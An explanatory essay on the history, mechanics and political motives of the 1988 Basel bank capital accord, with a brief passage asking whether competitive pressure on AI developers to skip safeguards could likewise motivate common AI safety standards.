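# Fair competition as a motive for the 1988 Basel accord, and whether it could motivate common AI safety standards

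## What was the 1988 Basel accord, and how does thin capital let a bank undercut its rivals?

The 1988 Basel accord, now called Basel I, was the first international agreement on how much capital a bank must have. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. Central bankers and bank supervisors from twelve countries agreed on the text in July 1988. By the end of 1992, those countries' international banks were to have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk.

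The officials said they wanted to make banks safer and to reduce the advantage of banks whose home governments let them run on thin capital, which in the 1980s meant Japanese banks above all. The second aim is relevant to AI because companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that regulate them, may also hold back from precautions that a rival can skip.

### What capital does, and why banks want less of it

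Suppose a bank has lent out $100 million, of which $94 million came from depositors and other lenders and $6 million from its shareholders. The shareholders' stake is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay $4 million, the capital shrinks to $2 million and the bank can still repay everyone it owes. If the shareholders had put in only $3 million and the bank had borrowed the rest, the same loss would leave it $1 million short of what it owes. The capital ratio, which is capital divided by assets, was 6% before the loss in the first case and 3% in the second.

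Capital is a source of money for a bank, like deposits, and the bank has lent it out with the rest. A rule that demands more capital changes whose money is at risk in the loans, but does not lock funds away. News reports often describe banks as "holding" capital or "setting it aside", and the Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* treats this as a basic error.

Governments have two reasons to impose such a rule, both given by the Bank of England official George Blunden in *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977). Supervisors protect depositors, who cannot easily judge a bank for themselves. They also protect the banking system as a whole, because banks borrow from one another and the default of a fairly small one can bring down others. Shareholders bear only part of that wider damage, so they are likely to prefer less capital than would suit the public. According to the Bank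 of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), more capital means higher borrowing costs for households and firms but fewer and milder financial crises.

Banks resist holding more capital because money from shareholders is expensive. Shareholders are repaid last if the bank fails, so they ask for a higher return than depositors do. Brookings's *Higher Bank Capital Requirements Would Come at a Price* gives several reasons why this gap matters more for banks than theory suggests. In most rich countries, a company can deduct interest from its taxable profit but not dividends. Governments insure deposits, and investors expect some rescue in a general crisis, so lenders accept low interest even from a bank with little capital. New shares also tend to sell at a discount because buyers suspect that managers issue them when the price is high.

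### The committee in Basel

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a standing group of officials who meet at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland, wrote the accord. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of leading industrial countries, created the committee at the end of 1974. According to the committee's own history, they acted after serious disturbances in currency and banking markets, notably the failure of the West German bank Herstatt.

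The governors' founding instructions, which Goodhart (2011) reproduces in *External and foreign exchange issues*, concerned the solvency and liquidity of banks, and fair competition played no part in them. The governors asked the new committee to give particular attention to an early warning system, but the members soon found that they were unwilling to set one up. The Committee also did not begin by writing common rules. Blunden, its first chairman, told a summer school for bankers in June 1977 that it "deliberately does not aim at attempts to harmonise supervisory systems". He thought supervision would remain a jealously guarded national matter.

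National capital rules differed widely before the accord. According to Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, continental European countries tended in 1975 to require risk-weighted ratios, while the English-speaking countries had no formal ratio. Countries also disagreed on what counted as capital. Germany excluded subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts, while Luxembourg let it make up to half of a bank's capital.

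Such differences can give a bank a commercial advantage unrelated to how well it is managed. Competitive equality, or a level playing field, means that no firm gains an advantage from laxer rules at home. The idea was already familiar in the 1970s, when some countries made foreign banks provide separate capital for their local branches. Blunden said the main purpose of this requirement was to equalise conditions between those branches and properly capitalised domestic banks.

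The Basel Committee's interest in a common capital ratio grew in the early 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis raised fears that the main international banks had too little capital for their risks. The Committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final text, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, in July 1988. Its two objectives, set out in paragraph 3, are "to strengthen the soundness and stability of the international banking system" and to treat banks consistently wherever they are based, and so to diminish "an existing source of competitive inequality" between international banks.

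The Basel Committee's 1987 draft, *Proposals for International Convergence of capital measurement and standards*, lists the same two objectives in the same order, but it aims to remove "an important source" of competitive inequality rather than diminish it. When banks sent in comments, the Committee refused changes that would have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital or altered the scheme's "competitive neutrality". Whether the order of the objectives matches the order of the members' real concerns is disputed.

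The accord was not a treaty. The members in 1988 came from Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and paragraph 51 left each country to decide how to introduce the rules under its own law. A bank therefore had to obey the 8% minimum only once its own authorities had adopted it. In the United States, four federal agencies did so in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, an archived summary of the American regulations. The Basel Committee's charter (2018) describes the same arrangement, in which members decide by consensus, have no authority above that of national governments, and make decisions that have no legal force.

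### How the 8% rule worked

A supervisor applying the accord needed two numbers for each bank, its capital and its risk-weighted assets. Both took some negotiating.

The members split capital into two tiers. Tier 1, or core capital, consists of ordinary shares, certain permanent preference shares, and disclosed reserves, which are mostly past profits the bank has kept. Tier 2, or supplementary capital, includes weaker forms: hidden reserves, general provisions against future loan losses, instruments that mix features of debt and shares, and subordinated debt with an original term of more than five years. Tier 2 counts only up to the amount of tier 1, and subordinated debt only up to half of tier 1. One country, unnamed in the text, maintained that only core capital should count.

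Tier 2 could also include unrealised gains on shares, meaning the rise in value of shares that a bank still held and recorded in its accounts at purchase cost. The members cut these gains by 55% to allow for falling markets and for the tax due on a sale. A bank that had paid $10 million for shares now worth $30 million could add 45% of the $20 million gain, or $9 million, to its tier 2 capital. National authorities could exclude these gains, as Britain and the United States did, but Japan let its banks count them (O'Brien and Browne, 1992, *A "Credit Crunch"?*).

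The accord assigns each type of asset a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts when the supervisor calculates the required capital. The weights are 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Cash and claims on the governments of countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, carry a weight of 0. Claims on banks in those countries carry 20%, home mortgages 50%, and loans to private companies 100%. Each country can choose whether to use the 10% weight, for example for claims on its own public bodies.

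A small portfolio shows the calculation.

| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonds of an OECD government | 25 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Home mortgages | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 |

The bank needs capital of 8% of $50 million, or $4 million, and at least half of that must be tier 1. If it sells the government bonds and lends the proceeds to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise to $75 million and the requirement rises to $6 million, although its total assets have not changed.

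The Committee preferred this method to a plain ratio of capital to total assets partly because it gave a fairer basis for comparing banking systems with different structures. It also did not discourage banks from keeping safe, easily sold assets, and it made it easier to include promises that did not appear on the balance sheet. If a bank guaranteed a company's debt, the full amount counted as though the bank had made the loan. An unused promise to lend counted at half its amount if it ran for more than a year, and otherwise did not count.

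The weights are crude, as the Committee admitted when it wrote of "broad-brush judgements". A loan to the soundest company needs as much capital as a loan to one near bankruptcy. The ratio also deals almost entirely with credit risk, the risk that a borrower will not repay, and leaves out losses from changes in interest rates.

The accord gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach the full 8% minimum, including 4% in tier 1, with an interim minimum of 7.25% for the end of 1990. Any country could require more. By comparison, the Bank of England judged in December 2025 that tier 1 requirements for the British banking system should be about 13% of risk-weighted assets, though the definitions have changed a good deal since 1988.

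### The arithmetic of undercutting

Suppose that a bank can borrow at 5% a year and that its shareholders want 15%. If *k* is the share of each loan that comes from shareholders, the lowest interest rate at which the bank can lend without disappointing them is:

break-even loan rate = (1 − *k*) × cost of debt + *k* × required return on equity

A bank with 6% capital must charge 0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 15%, or 5.60%. A bank with 3% capital must charge 0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 15%, or 5.30%. Each percentage point of capital adds ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) to the rate.

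A gap of 30 basis points is worth $300,000 a year on a $100 million loan. This mattered because margins on large international loans were thin. O'Brien and Browne put the average spread on syndicated loans, which several banks make together, at 50 basis points in 1990. A thinly capitalised bank with a 30-point advantage could take business from its rivals and still satisfy its shareholders. If the better-capitalised bank matched the price of 5.30%, its shareholders would earn 10% instead of the 15% they wanted.

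Instead of cutting its price, the thinly capitalised bank can charge 5.60% like its rival and earn 25% for its shareholders. It can also grow faster, since $6 million of capital supports $200 million of loans at a ratio of 3% but only $100 million at 6%. An observer who looked only at loan prices could therefore miss the bank's advantage.

If both banks have to meet the accord's 8% capital requirement on company loans, they break even at the same loan rate. That rate is 5.80% if all the capital is shares, and 5.40% in the best case, where half is tier 2 capital that costs the same as ordinary debt.

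The example is heavily simplified. It has no taxes, loan defaults or running costs, and in it the return that shareholders want does not depend on how much the bank borrows.

Leaving out defaults and running costs has little effect on the gap, because they would raise both banks' rates by about the same amount if the banks made similar loans. Tax widens the gap. O'Brien and Browne derive a version of the formula that includes a corporate tax rate, and it matches the example when the tax is zero. At a tax rate of 40%, the gap between the two banks doubles to 60 basis points, because a bank must earn enough to pay the tax before it can pay its shareholders.

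The assumption about shareholders is far more contentious. A bank with 3% capital is a riskier investment than one with 6%, so its shareholders should want more than 15%. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in the 1950s that, in an idealised market, this effect exactly cancels the saving from using less equity. In the example, investors would demand 25% from the thinner bank, which is exactly what it earns by charging 5.60%, so it could not undercut its rival. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues therefore argue in *Fallacies, irrelevant facts, and myths in the discussion of capital regulation* that it is incorrect to assume the required return stays fixed when capital requirements rise.

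They mainly dispute the claim that bank equity is expensive for society, and they distinguish social costs from a bank's private ones. When a bank pays less tax or borrows cheaply behind a government guarantee, taxpayers bear the cost, so society saves nothing overall. The bank still saves money, which it can use to undercut a competitor, so the objection shrinks the advantage in the example but doesn't remove it.

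Evidence on loan prices suggests that the effect in the example is about the right size. D'Amario, de-Ramon and Francis (2026), in *Revisiting the economic cost of bank capital*, used British data from 1991 to 2024 and found that one extra percentage point of capital went with margins on company loans roughly 7 to 10 basis points higher. They found no statistically significant long-run effect on home mortgages. Thin capital would then help a bank mainly in lending to companies.

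The example also assumes that both banks have the same cost of equity. O'Brien and Browne cite estimates by Steven Zimmer and Robert McCauley that put the average cost of equity for banks between 1984 and 1988 at 3.2% in Japan, 6.9% in Germany, 10% in Britain and 12% in the United States. A common capital ratio makes *k* equal but does not remove such differences.

### The same question about AI

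A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Safeguards are the tests, security measures, usage limits and release delays that a developer uses to reduce a model's dangers. They take money, staff and computing power, and a delay gives competitors time. A bank can state how much an extra percentage point of capital adds to the price of a loan. It is much less clear whether safeguards impose a comparable cost on a developer, so that a less careful rival could skip them and charge lower prices or grow faster.

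## How did complaints about Japanese banks lead to an international rule?

The American campaign for a common capital rule began with the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, in which Mexico, Argentina and Brazil could not keep up their debt payments. The nine largest American banks had lent the three countries an amount equal to 140% of the banks' own capital, according to the political scientist Thomas Oatley in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. If the countries had repaid less than about 29 cents on the dollar, the losses would have used up all the banks' capital.

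The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, to give the debtor governments new loans so they could keep paying the banks. The banks would in turn reschedule their old loans and make some new ones. The IMF needed 47% more money to do this, and Congress had to approve the American share of the increase, which was $8.4 billion.

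Many members of Congress disliked the idea. *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) quotes the chairman of the House Banking Committee as saying in December 1982 that, with millions out of work, few would welcome "an international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers". But Congress also feared that refusing would deepen the crisis and hurt American exports. It agreed to fund the IMF in exchange for stricter bank regulation, including higher capital requirements. The congressional audit office, the GAO, likewise traced the resulting law to the debate over the IMF subscription.

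The banks opposed the second half of the trade, tighter capital rules. Regulators tried to head off legislation with a mild five-point plan that contained no formal capital standard, but the banks rejected even that. The banks also successfully challenged the regulators' legal authority to set capital levels, and according to Blom, this tipped Congress towards a strict law.

They mainly argued that a rule for American banks alone would shift business to foreign banks. In a 1982 survey by the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and officials, American bankers had already named capital standards as a handicap in competing with Japanese banks. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had some sympathy with this complaint. He told Congress that "carrying more capital is a cost" and that it was important to have a common international approach as far as possible.

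### The wording of the 1983 Act

The International Lending Supervision Act became law on 30 November 1983. Later accounts differ on how tightly it tied American capital rules to a deal with other countries. Oatley writes that Congress linked higher requirements at home to reaching an international agreement. Blom writes that the Act imposed a capital standard on all American banks and gave the Federal Reserve a mandate to seek agreement abroad.

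The law's text is closer to Blom's account. *International Lending Supervision*, as codified in the United States Code (2010), requires that each federal banking agency "shall cause banking institutions to achieve and maintain adequate capital" by setting minimum levels. If a bank falls short, the agency may treat the shortfall as an unsafe practice and may order the bank to submit a plan for raising its capital.

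The provision on foreign banks is much weaker. The chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary "shall encourage" foreign governments and supervisors to work toward "maintaining and, where appropriate, strengthening" the capital of banks that lend internationally. Under another clause, the American agencies are to consult foreign supervisors to reach understandings on "effective and consistent supervisory policies and practices" in international lending.

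These provisions do not give a figure for the ratio or mention competition, and they do not require the American agencies to wait for other countries before setting a minimum. The Federal Reserve later wrote that the agencies adopted their own minimum before the international effort produced the accord, because banks had been slow to respond to their growing risks. It required "primary capital", essentially shareholders' equity and loan-loss reserves, of at least 5.5% of total assets.

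Oatley's link between the two is therefore better understood as political. The regulators had the legal power to raise the American minimum by themselves, but whenever they tried, the banks could object that their Japanese competitors faced looser rules.

### What the complaint rested on

Japanese banks held 5% of international bank assets in 1980, 23% in 1984 and 38% in 1988, according to *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura, 2005), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with Japanese officials. By 1988 the American share was a third of Japan's.

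Japanese banks also took business inside the United States. At the end of 1987 they made 13% of commercial and industrial loans there, up from less than 1% a decade earlier. By the late 1980s they had 424 branches and about a quarter of the market in California, where many had followed Japanese manufacturers and several had bought local banks.

In Britain, foreign banks held about 60% of financial assets both in July 1982 and in July 1988, but the Japanese share rose from 16.9% to 24%. Japanese banks evidently took most of that share from other foreign banks. In Germany, where the big banks had close ties to industry, Japanese banks held only 1% of the market in 1986. So it is not surprising that the pressure for a common rule came from Washington and London.

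Figures also supported the complaint about capital. In May 1986 Japan's Ministry of Finance issued guidance asking all banks to hold capital of at least 4% of their assets, not counting unrealised gains on shares. In March 1987 none of the thirteen city banks, the large commercial banks that operated across Japan, met this target. Their ratios ranged from 2.59% at Hokkaido Takushoku to 3.59% at Daiwa. Over the next six months eight of the thirteen let their ratios fall further, and the ministry had no power to punish them.

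The guidance had a second, much easier test for banks with branches abroad. It required a capital ratio of 6% but let banks count 70% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. These gains were large because Japanese banks had owned shares in other companies for decades. On this measure, the same thirteen banks reported ratios between 8.7% and 11.3%. The ministry had wanted to count less because share prices are unpredictable, but accepted 70% as a compromise with the banks.

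It is harder to say how much of the Japanese expansion came from low capital ratios. Tamura also lists Japan's trade surplus, low interest rates at home between 1986 and 1989, the strong yen after 1985, financial deregulation and the spread of Japanese manufacturers abroad. American banks had cut back their lending in London after the debt crisis, and Japanese banks moved into the gap. The argument about undercutting assumes that Japanese banks set their prices by return on equity, which Tamura doubts. French banks, most of them state-owned, also had low ratios but provoked much less outcry. American bankers were complaining about a real difference in rules, but it cannot explain all the business they lost.

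### A yawn in Basel

Volcker took Congress's request to the Basel Committee in the spring of 1984 (May according to Tamura, March according to Blom). A Federal Reserve official who was present recalled that his speech was "greeted with a yawn".

The other members lacked interest partly because supervisors could already compare banks' capital across countries without changing any national rule. The framework the Committee had drawn up for this in 1983 sorted capital into five classes, from ordinary shares down to subordinated debt. Every country recognised the top class, but nine of the twelve did not recognise the next one, undisclosed reserves. A common minimum would force some countries to disqualify capital on which their own banks relied. The European Community was also preparing its own rules.

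The Committee asked its chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, to recommend ways of comparing capital and of reaching adequate minimum standards "over time". That May, Volcker and the Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, told Congress that the difficulties were substantial. A year later, a Congressional Research Service briefing (1985) still described supervisors' attention to capital ratios as uneven across countries.

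The slow technical work was still useful, because a common ratio needs a common way to count assets as well as capital. The American, Canadian and Japanese supervisors had been using ratios that ignored risk, but through their meetings in Basel they came to accept risk weights. Japan's Ministry of Finance began to prepare for the change in the summer of 1985. By October 1986, when bank supervisors from around the world met in Amsterdam, the Committee could report broad agreement on what capital should consist of and a preference for weighting assets by risk.

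### The pact between Washington and London

In January 1986 the three American banking agencies published a proposal for a risk-weighted capital requirement. They were worried about the rapid growth of guarantees and other promises that did not appear on banks' balance sheets, and saw that American rules were diverging from the risk-weighted systems of other countries. The banks replied, as they had in 1983, that they would lose business to foreign competitors that did not face the same requirement. They added that American financial firms other than banks would also escape it.

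The regulators concluded that they could not get the rule approved at home unless a similar one applied abroad. They approached Britain, whose system already resembled their proposal, instead of continuing to negotiate in Basel, where progress had been slow, or imposing the rule on American banks alone. The Bank of England had used risk weights for some years, and the American proposal borrowed from its method. American banks also had their largest European presence in London.

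Tamura gives three reasons why the Bank of England agreed. The "Big Bang" deregulated London's securities markets in 1986, and the Bank wanted a common way to deal with off-balance-sheet business. The Bank also objected to the capital standard then emerging in the European Community, and a joint position with the Americans would help it resist. The only reason related to Japan was that banks in London were under pressure from thinly capitalised Japanese competitors.

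Brian Quinn of the Bank of England and William Taylor of the Federal Reserve began negotiating in the autumn of 1986. Their main difficulty was defining capital, since each side accepted some instruments that the other did not. For example, the Americans counted certain convertible bonds and the British counted certain perpetual preference shares. They agreed on two classes of capital. Capital immediately available to absorb losses counted without limit, while the disputed instruments counted only up to a fraction of the first class, so neither country had to give up its own definition entirely. The two tiers of the 1988 accord come from this compromise.

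The two countries published their agreement on 8 January 1987. They hoped to build on it with other countries to reach "a more consistent international framework", as the law professor Cynthia Lichtenstein (1988) notes in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*. The American agencies published matching draft regulations but held off finalizing them until more countries had joined.

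An agreement between only Britain and the United States did not address the bankers' objection. Ira Stepanian, the president of the Bank of Boston, complained that it left out a large part of world banking, including Japan, which by then had seven of the world's ten largest banks. If the two governments had stopped there, British and American banks would have faced stricter rules that did not apply to their main rivals, the Japanese banks.

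### Why Japan came to the table

American officials had approached the Japanese government before the announcement. In November 1986 Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the Ministry of Finance to send officials to discuss coordination on capital. Over dinner in New York in early December, Corrigan told three of them that an agreement with the British was close and sounded them out about joining. They made no commitment because they knew little about its terms, and took the question home to discuss with the banks.

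Japanese bankers were indignant at the plan, which they saw as a political attempt to slow their growth by removing their advantage in the cost of funds. Mitsui Bank, whose president then chaired the national bankers' federation, sent a formal comment to the authorities of all three countries. It argued that unrealised gains on shares had long served as a buffer against loan losses, that Japanese loans were generally secured by property or other collateral, and that Japanese supervisors continuously checked the soundness of banks' assets. Tamura finds these arguments unconvincing because the banks were ignoring their own country's capital guidance.

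But the banks felt they could not refuse. New York and London were the two largest international banking centres, and the banks believed they might be shut out of them if Japan stayed outside the scheme. London would have been especially hard to replace, because the banks borrowed dollars from other banks there to lend to Japanese manufacturers.

Blom calls the threat "not-always-subtle" and reports that the American authorities postponed licences for several Japanese banks that wanted to enter the US market, while British and American policymakers made statements meant to pressure Japan into agreeing. Blom does not name the banks or say how long they waited, so it is hard to judge how far the Americans would have gone. The Japanese banks took the threat seriously enough that they stopped arguing about whether to join and concentrated on the terms.

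The Ministry of Finance had its own reasons to negotiate. By Tamura's account, it had been trying since the early 1980s to make the banks hold more capital, but the banks had blocked or weakened each attempt. Its officials worried that Japanese banks were expanding abroad with too little capital and had little experience managing risk, because the government had never let a bank fail. An international agreement would give the ministry power over the banks that it lacked at home. But Blom reports that the ministry saw no need for higher capital, and scholars still disagree about how willing it was to negotiate.

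### Forty-five per cent

In April 1987 the Basel Committee decided to build a common standard on the British and American proposal, which did not count unrealised gains on shares as capital. The Japanese delegates objected, but no other member supported them. The Americans and British replied that share prices were too volatile, and the Germans opposed any widening of the definition of capital. Japan withheld its full commitment until the others took the gains into account.

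The Americans could not proceed without Japan, because their own banks were complaining about Japanese competition. In early June, Taylor led a delegation to Tokyo. Japanese officials had used roughly the British and American formula to calculate the capital ratios of the three countries' major banks. British banks came out very high, American banks in the middle and Japanese banks extremely low. The officials then compared this ranking with credit ratings from Moody's, an American company that assesses how likely borrowers are to repay.

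Moody's gave its top rating, Aaa, to nine Japanese banks. Among the large American banks in Tamura's table, only J.P. Morgan had that rating. Citicorp was four grades lower at A1, and BankAmerica had fallen below investment grade, to Ba1. Tamura's figures for seven of the city banks show how different the same bank could look.

| Bank | Capital ratio without unrealised gains, March 1987 | Capital ratio with 70% of gains counted, March 1987 | Moody's rating, June 1987 |
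| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dai-Ichi Kangyo | 2.87% | 9.66% | Aaa |
| Sumitomo | 3.1% | 9.1% | Aaa |
| Fuji | 3.31% | 9.70% | Aaa |
| Mitsubishi | 3.2% | 11.3% | Aaa |
| Sanwa | 3.02% | 9.36% | Aaa |
| Bank of Tokyo | 3.53% | 9.19% | Aa1 |
| Tokai | 2.92% | 9.7% | Aa2 |

(The ratios with gains are measured against risk-weighted assets and the others against total assets, so the gains do not explain the whole difference.)

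The Japanese officials argued that something must be wrong with a formula that ranked the banks the market trusted most at the bottom. This argument was effective in debate but weaker than it looked, because a rating reflects the chance that lenders will be repaid from any source. Lenders to a Japanese bank could count on a government that did not let banks fail, which would have supported a high rating even if the bank's own capital was thin. Still, the American delegation dropped its blanket opposition and indicated that part of the gains could count as capital. In return, the Japanese promised to join the effort to set a common rule.

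Later that month, at a meeting in Brussels, Japan accepted the plan in principle and the Committee adopted the two-tier definition of capital. The unrealised gains could count towards the second tier but not towards core capital. How much of them would count was still undecided.

Japan first asked for 70%, the figure in its own guidance. Its banks grew more relaxed over the summer because the Tokyo stock market was rising, and a smaller fraction of their larger gains would be enough. In August the bankers' federation dropped its demand for 70%, saying "We can't accept zero, but we are flexible". The ministry had been leaking selected news of the talks to the banks and warning them that the terms might be severe, so that they would start raising capital early. They began in April 1987 and sold about 10 trillion yen of new equity over three years, but their assets grew just as fast.

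Officials from Japan, the United States and Britain met in London on 13 September 1987 and agreed that banks could count as capital 45% of the unrealized gains on shares they held. The figure came from the Japanese tax system. A bank that sold the shares would pay 50 to 60% of the profit in tax, leaving about 45% to cover losses.

The 55% deduction in the Basel Committee's December draft had to cover both tax and falling share prices. But if tax alone would take 50 to 60%, the deduction left almost nothing for a fall in the market. This weakness became plain when Tokyo share prices collapsed after 1989.

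Japan got less of what it wanted on collateral. Its officials wanted a lower risk weight for secured company loans, because Japanese banks demanded collateral even from the best-known firms. The draft gave a lower weight only to loans secured by cash, domestic government securities or a borrower's own home. One member country, which the draft does not name, still held that land and commercial mortgages should count towards a lower weight.

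Japan had more success on how to treat banks' holdings of each other's shares. If two banks buy each other's newly issued shares, both report more capital, but no outsider has put in any money. Dai-Ichi Kangyo, for instance, owned 3.4% of the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, which owned 2.7% of Dai-Ichi Kangyo. Britain and France made banks deduct such holdings from their capital. But the holdings were common in Japan, and American banks also held stakes in other banks, hoping that Congress would relax the limits on banking across state lines. The Committee let each national authority decide whether to require the deduction, but opposed share swaps designed to inflate capital.

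### The choice of 8%

The negotiators had settled most of the definition of capital before they settled the minimum. This order made sense, because what counted as capital determined how hard a given minimum would be to meet. Japan's city banks would have found 4% demanding if none of their unrealised gains counted, but with 70% of those gains included they already had more than 8%.

According to its draft, the Committee could set a low capital target that banks in every country could meet at once, or a higher one that would take time to reach but would strengthen the banks. It preferred the higher target. Ten of the twelve countries were ready to publish 8% as the basis for consultation. The other two supported higher capital but did not want to name a number until they had tested the framework and heard from their banks.

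Cooke later said that the Committee had set the 8% ratio "by the seat of the pants". It had not based the figure on a calculation of likely losses. The better-capitalised banks already had roughly this ratio, so mainly the other banks had to raise theirs. The Japanese delegates had expected a figure between 7 and 9% and did not object.

The two-tier structure made the 8% requirement easier for all banks to meet, since only half of it had to be core capital. It also limited what Japan had won in London, because a bank still needed 4% in core capital however large its unrealised gains were.

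Banks far below the standard had until the end of 1992 to reach it, but under the draft they were not to let their ratios fall in the meantime. Some members thought the weakest banks should aim for 5% in the short term.

### From the draft to the accord

The three largest financial powers had fixed the outline before the full Committee took up the London terms, and the smaller members resented this. Markus Lusser, vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, warned that countries could become less willing to cooperate internationally in the long run. Most members focused on protecting their own banks. France wanted loan-loss reserves to count as capital, because French banks had built up large ones after the debt crisis, while Germany pressed for a stricter definition of capital. As with the Japanese gains, the Committee settled much of the disagreement by letting disputed items count as second-tier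 capital.

The Committee published its proposals in December 1987 and allowed six months for consultation. Lichtenstein, writing in March 1988, was struck by how quickly the central banks of twelve countries had agreed on a detailed common standard. Less than two years earlier, the same supervisors had only encouraged one another to coordinate.

The consultation changed little. The Committee agreed, at American urging, to count a type of perpetual preference share as tier 1 capital. The draft had given long-term loans to foreign banks the full 100% risk weight, but at French urging the Committee extended the low weight for claims on banks to banks throughout the OECD. Banks in most countries said little in public because they hoped to win concessions when their own governments wrote the national rules.

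The central bank governors approved the final text in July 1988. It differed little in substance from what the three countries had agreed in London the previous September. Japan made its capital requirement legally binding in 1992, which the Ministry of Finance had failed to do in the early 1980s.

In 1988 Japanese bankers were broadly content. The stock market was still rising, and they expected to pass the 8% minimum easily. An officer of Dai-Ichi Kangyo said the bank would use its ratio in its marketing once it was well above the minimum.

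## Was the motive fair competition or safety?

Political scientists have argued since 1989 about why governments wanted the accord. They disagree partly because "it was about competition" can mean three things. The first is that governments aimed to remove the Japanese banks' advantage and cared little about safety. The second is that governments wanted safer banks but could not impose a strict rule at home unless foreign rivals had to follow it too. The third is that Japanese competition explains the timing, since supervisors had discussed bank capital from the 1970s onward but agreed on a minimum only in 1987 and 1988.

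The evidence best supports the claim that equal terms were a condition for the accord. Competition also explains part of the accord's timing. Fair competition seems to have been an aim of the American banks and some American officials, but not of most other governments or the American regulators who drafted the first version of the rule.

### A transfer from Japanese to American banks

In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue that the United States used the accord to move income from Japanese to American commercial banks, and that the accord offered no joint gain. They call such an agreement redistributive cooperation. For the accord, they reject the usual explanation in theories of international cooperation, that each government signs because it expects to be better off than without an agreement.

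Their explanation starts with the bargain Congress struck in 1983. A higher capital requirement for American banks alone would have pleased voters who resented the IMF money, but the banks would have lost business. If Japanese banks had to meet the same requirement, American banks could hope to win some of that business back. Much of the cost would then fall on foreign banks, whose owners had no vote in American elections.

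In a later essay, Oatley adds that safety did not require a common rule. Governments insure deposits and rescue failing banks, which tempts banks to take risks, so every government needs a capital rule, but each can write its own. Governments must also decide who supervises and insures a bank that operates in several countries, but they can divide that responsibility among themselves. If Oatley is right, a common ratio adds nothing to safety and only evens out the banks' costs.

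A government can normally refuse an agreement that would make it worse off, but Oatley and Nabors argue that the United States used its power in financial markets to deny Japan the option of carrying on as before. After Washington and London made their pact, Japan could either join or risk its banks losing access to New York and London, which could make joining sensible even if the agreement left Japan worse off than before.

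The argument is weakest in claiming that national rules were enough for safety. Banks lend to one another across borders, so one bank's failure can damage the banking systems of other countries, as Tamura notes. No government can fully protect itself by regulating only its own banks. American supervisors therefore had reason to care how much capital Japanese banks had, even if American banks had lost no customers to them. A stricter rule in Japan could have benefited both countries.

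### Regulators who could not act alone

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein gave the best-known explanation based on safety. In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (1989), he begins with the financial instruments and practices that bankers had developed since the early 1970s, which had made national rules largely ineffective for monitoring global banks. Supervisors were learning more about the risks and had reason to act together, but governments also wanted to attract banking business, and strict rules could drive it away.

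This conflict between making one's own banks safer and keeping them competitive is the regulator's dilemma. A common minimum capital requirement eases it, because a supervisor can then demand more capital without its banks losing business to foreign rivals. Every country could gain from such a rule, including one that would never have adopted it alone. Kapstein wrote about the accord again in *Supervising International Banks* (1991) and in a 1994 book, and attributed the breakthrough to American and British leadership and growing awareness of risk.

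Alexandre Lamfalussy, general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, made the same case at the time, according to the economist Edward Kane's contribution to *The supervisory implications of financial globalization* (1990). Lamfalussy held that authorities who set capital requirements in isolation come under competitive pressure to set them too low for the risks their banks run, and that financial firms then move to the countries with the lowest requirements.

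Kapstein's explanation fits poorly with the events of 1982 and 1983. Congress demanded that banks hold more capital, while American regulators were divided, and Blom describes the Federal Reserve in particular as backpedalling. If supervisors' growing knowledge of risk was the driving force, they should have demanded more capital before Congress did.

The political scientist David Singer, in a 2004 article and the book *Regulating Capital* (2007), argues that regulators have a more self-interested motive, which is to keep legislators from intervening in their work. Legislators may intervene after banks fail, or when banks complain that they are losing business because of regulation. In calm times, a regulator can find a rule that avoids both problems. But if banks grow weaker while foreign competition grows stronger, any domestic rule strict enough to calm fears of failure will lead banks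 to complain about foreign rivals. The regulator then has a reason to seek an international rule.

Singer's explanation fits the American regulators' change of behaviour better than Kapstein's does. In 1983 they tried to prevent a strict law. By January 1986 they were proposing a stricter rule themselves, and the banks were raising the same complaint about foreigners. Singer's explanation also accounts for why American regulators led and Japanese regulators did not, since Japanese banks were neither failing nor losing business to foreigners.

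### What Japanese officials stood to gain

Oatley and Nabors treat Japan as the loser. Tamura offers Japan's Ministry of Finance as a counterexample, because the ministry wanted more power over its own banks. Tamura argues that it had reasons to use foreign pressure (*gaiatsu*) for its own goals at home, and calls this a modified version of Kapstein's account, seen from a country that had to negotiate its way into a rule others had launched.

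Whether the accord offered a joint gain therefore depends on whose gains count. Japanese banks lost some freedom to grow with little capital, but the ministry gained authority over them. Japanese depositors and taxpayers would also gain if the banks became safer. Even if Oatley and Nabors are right that the accord hurt Japanese banks, it could still have benefited Japan as a whole.

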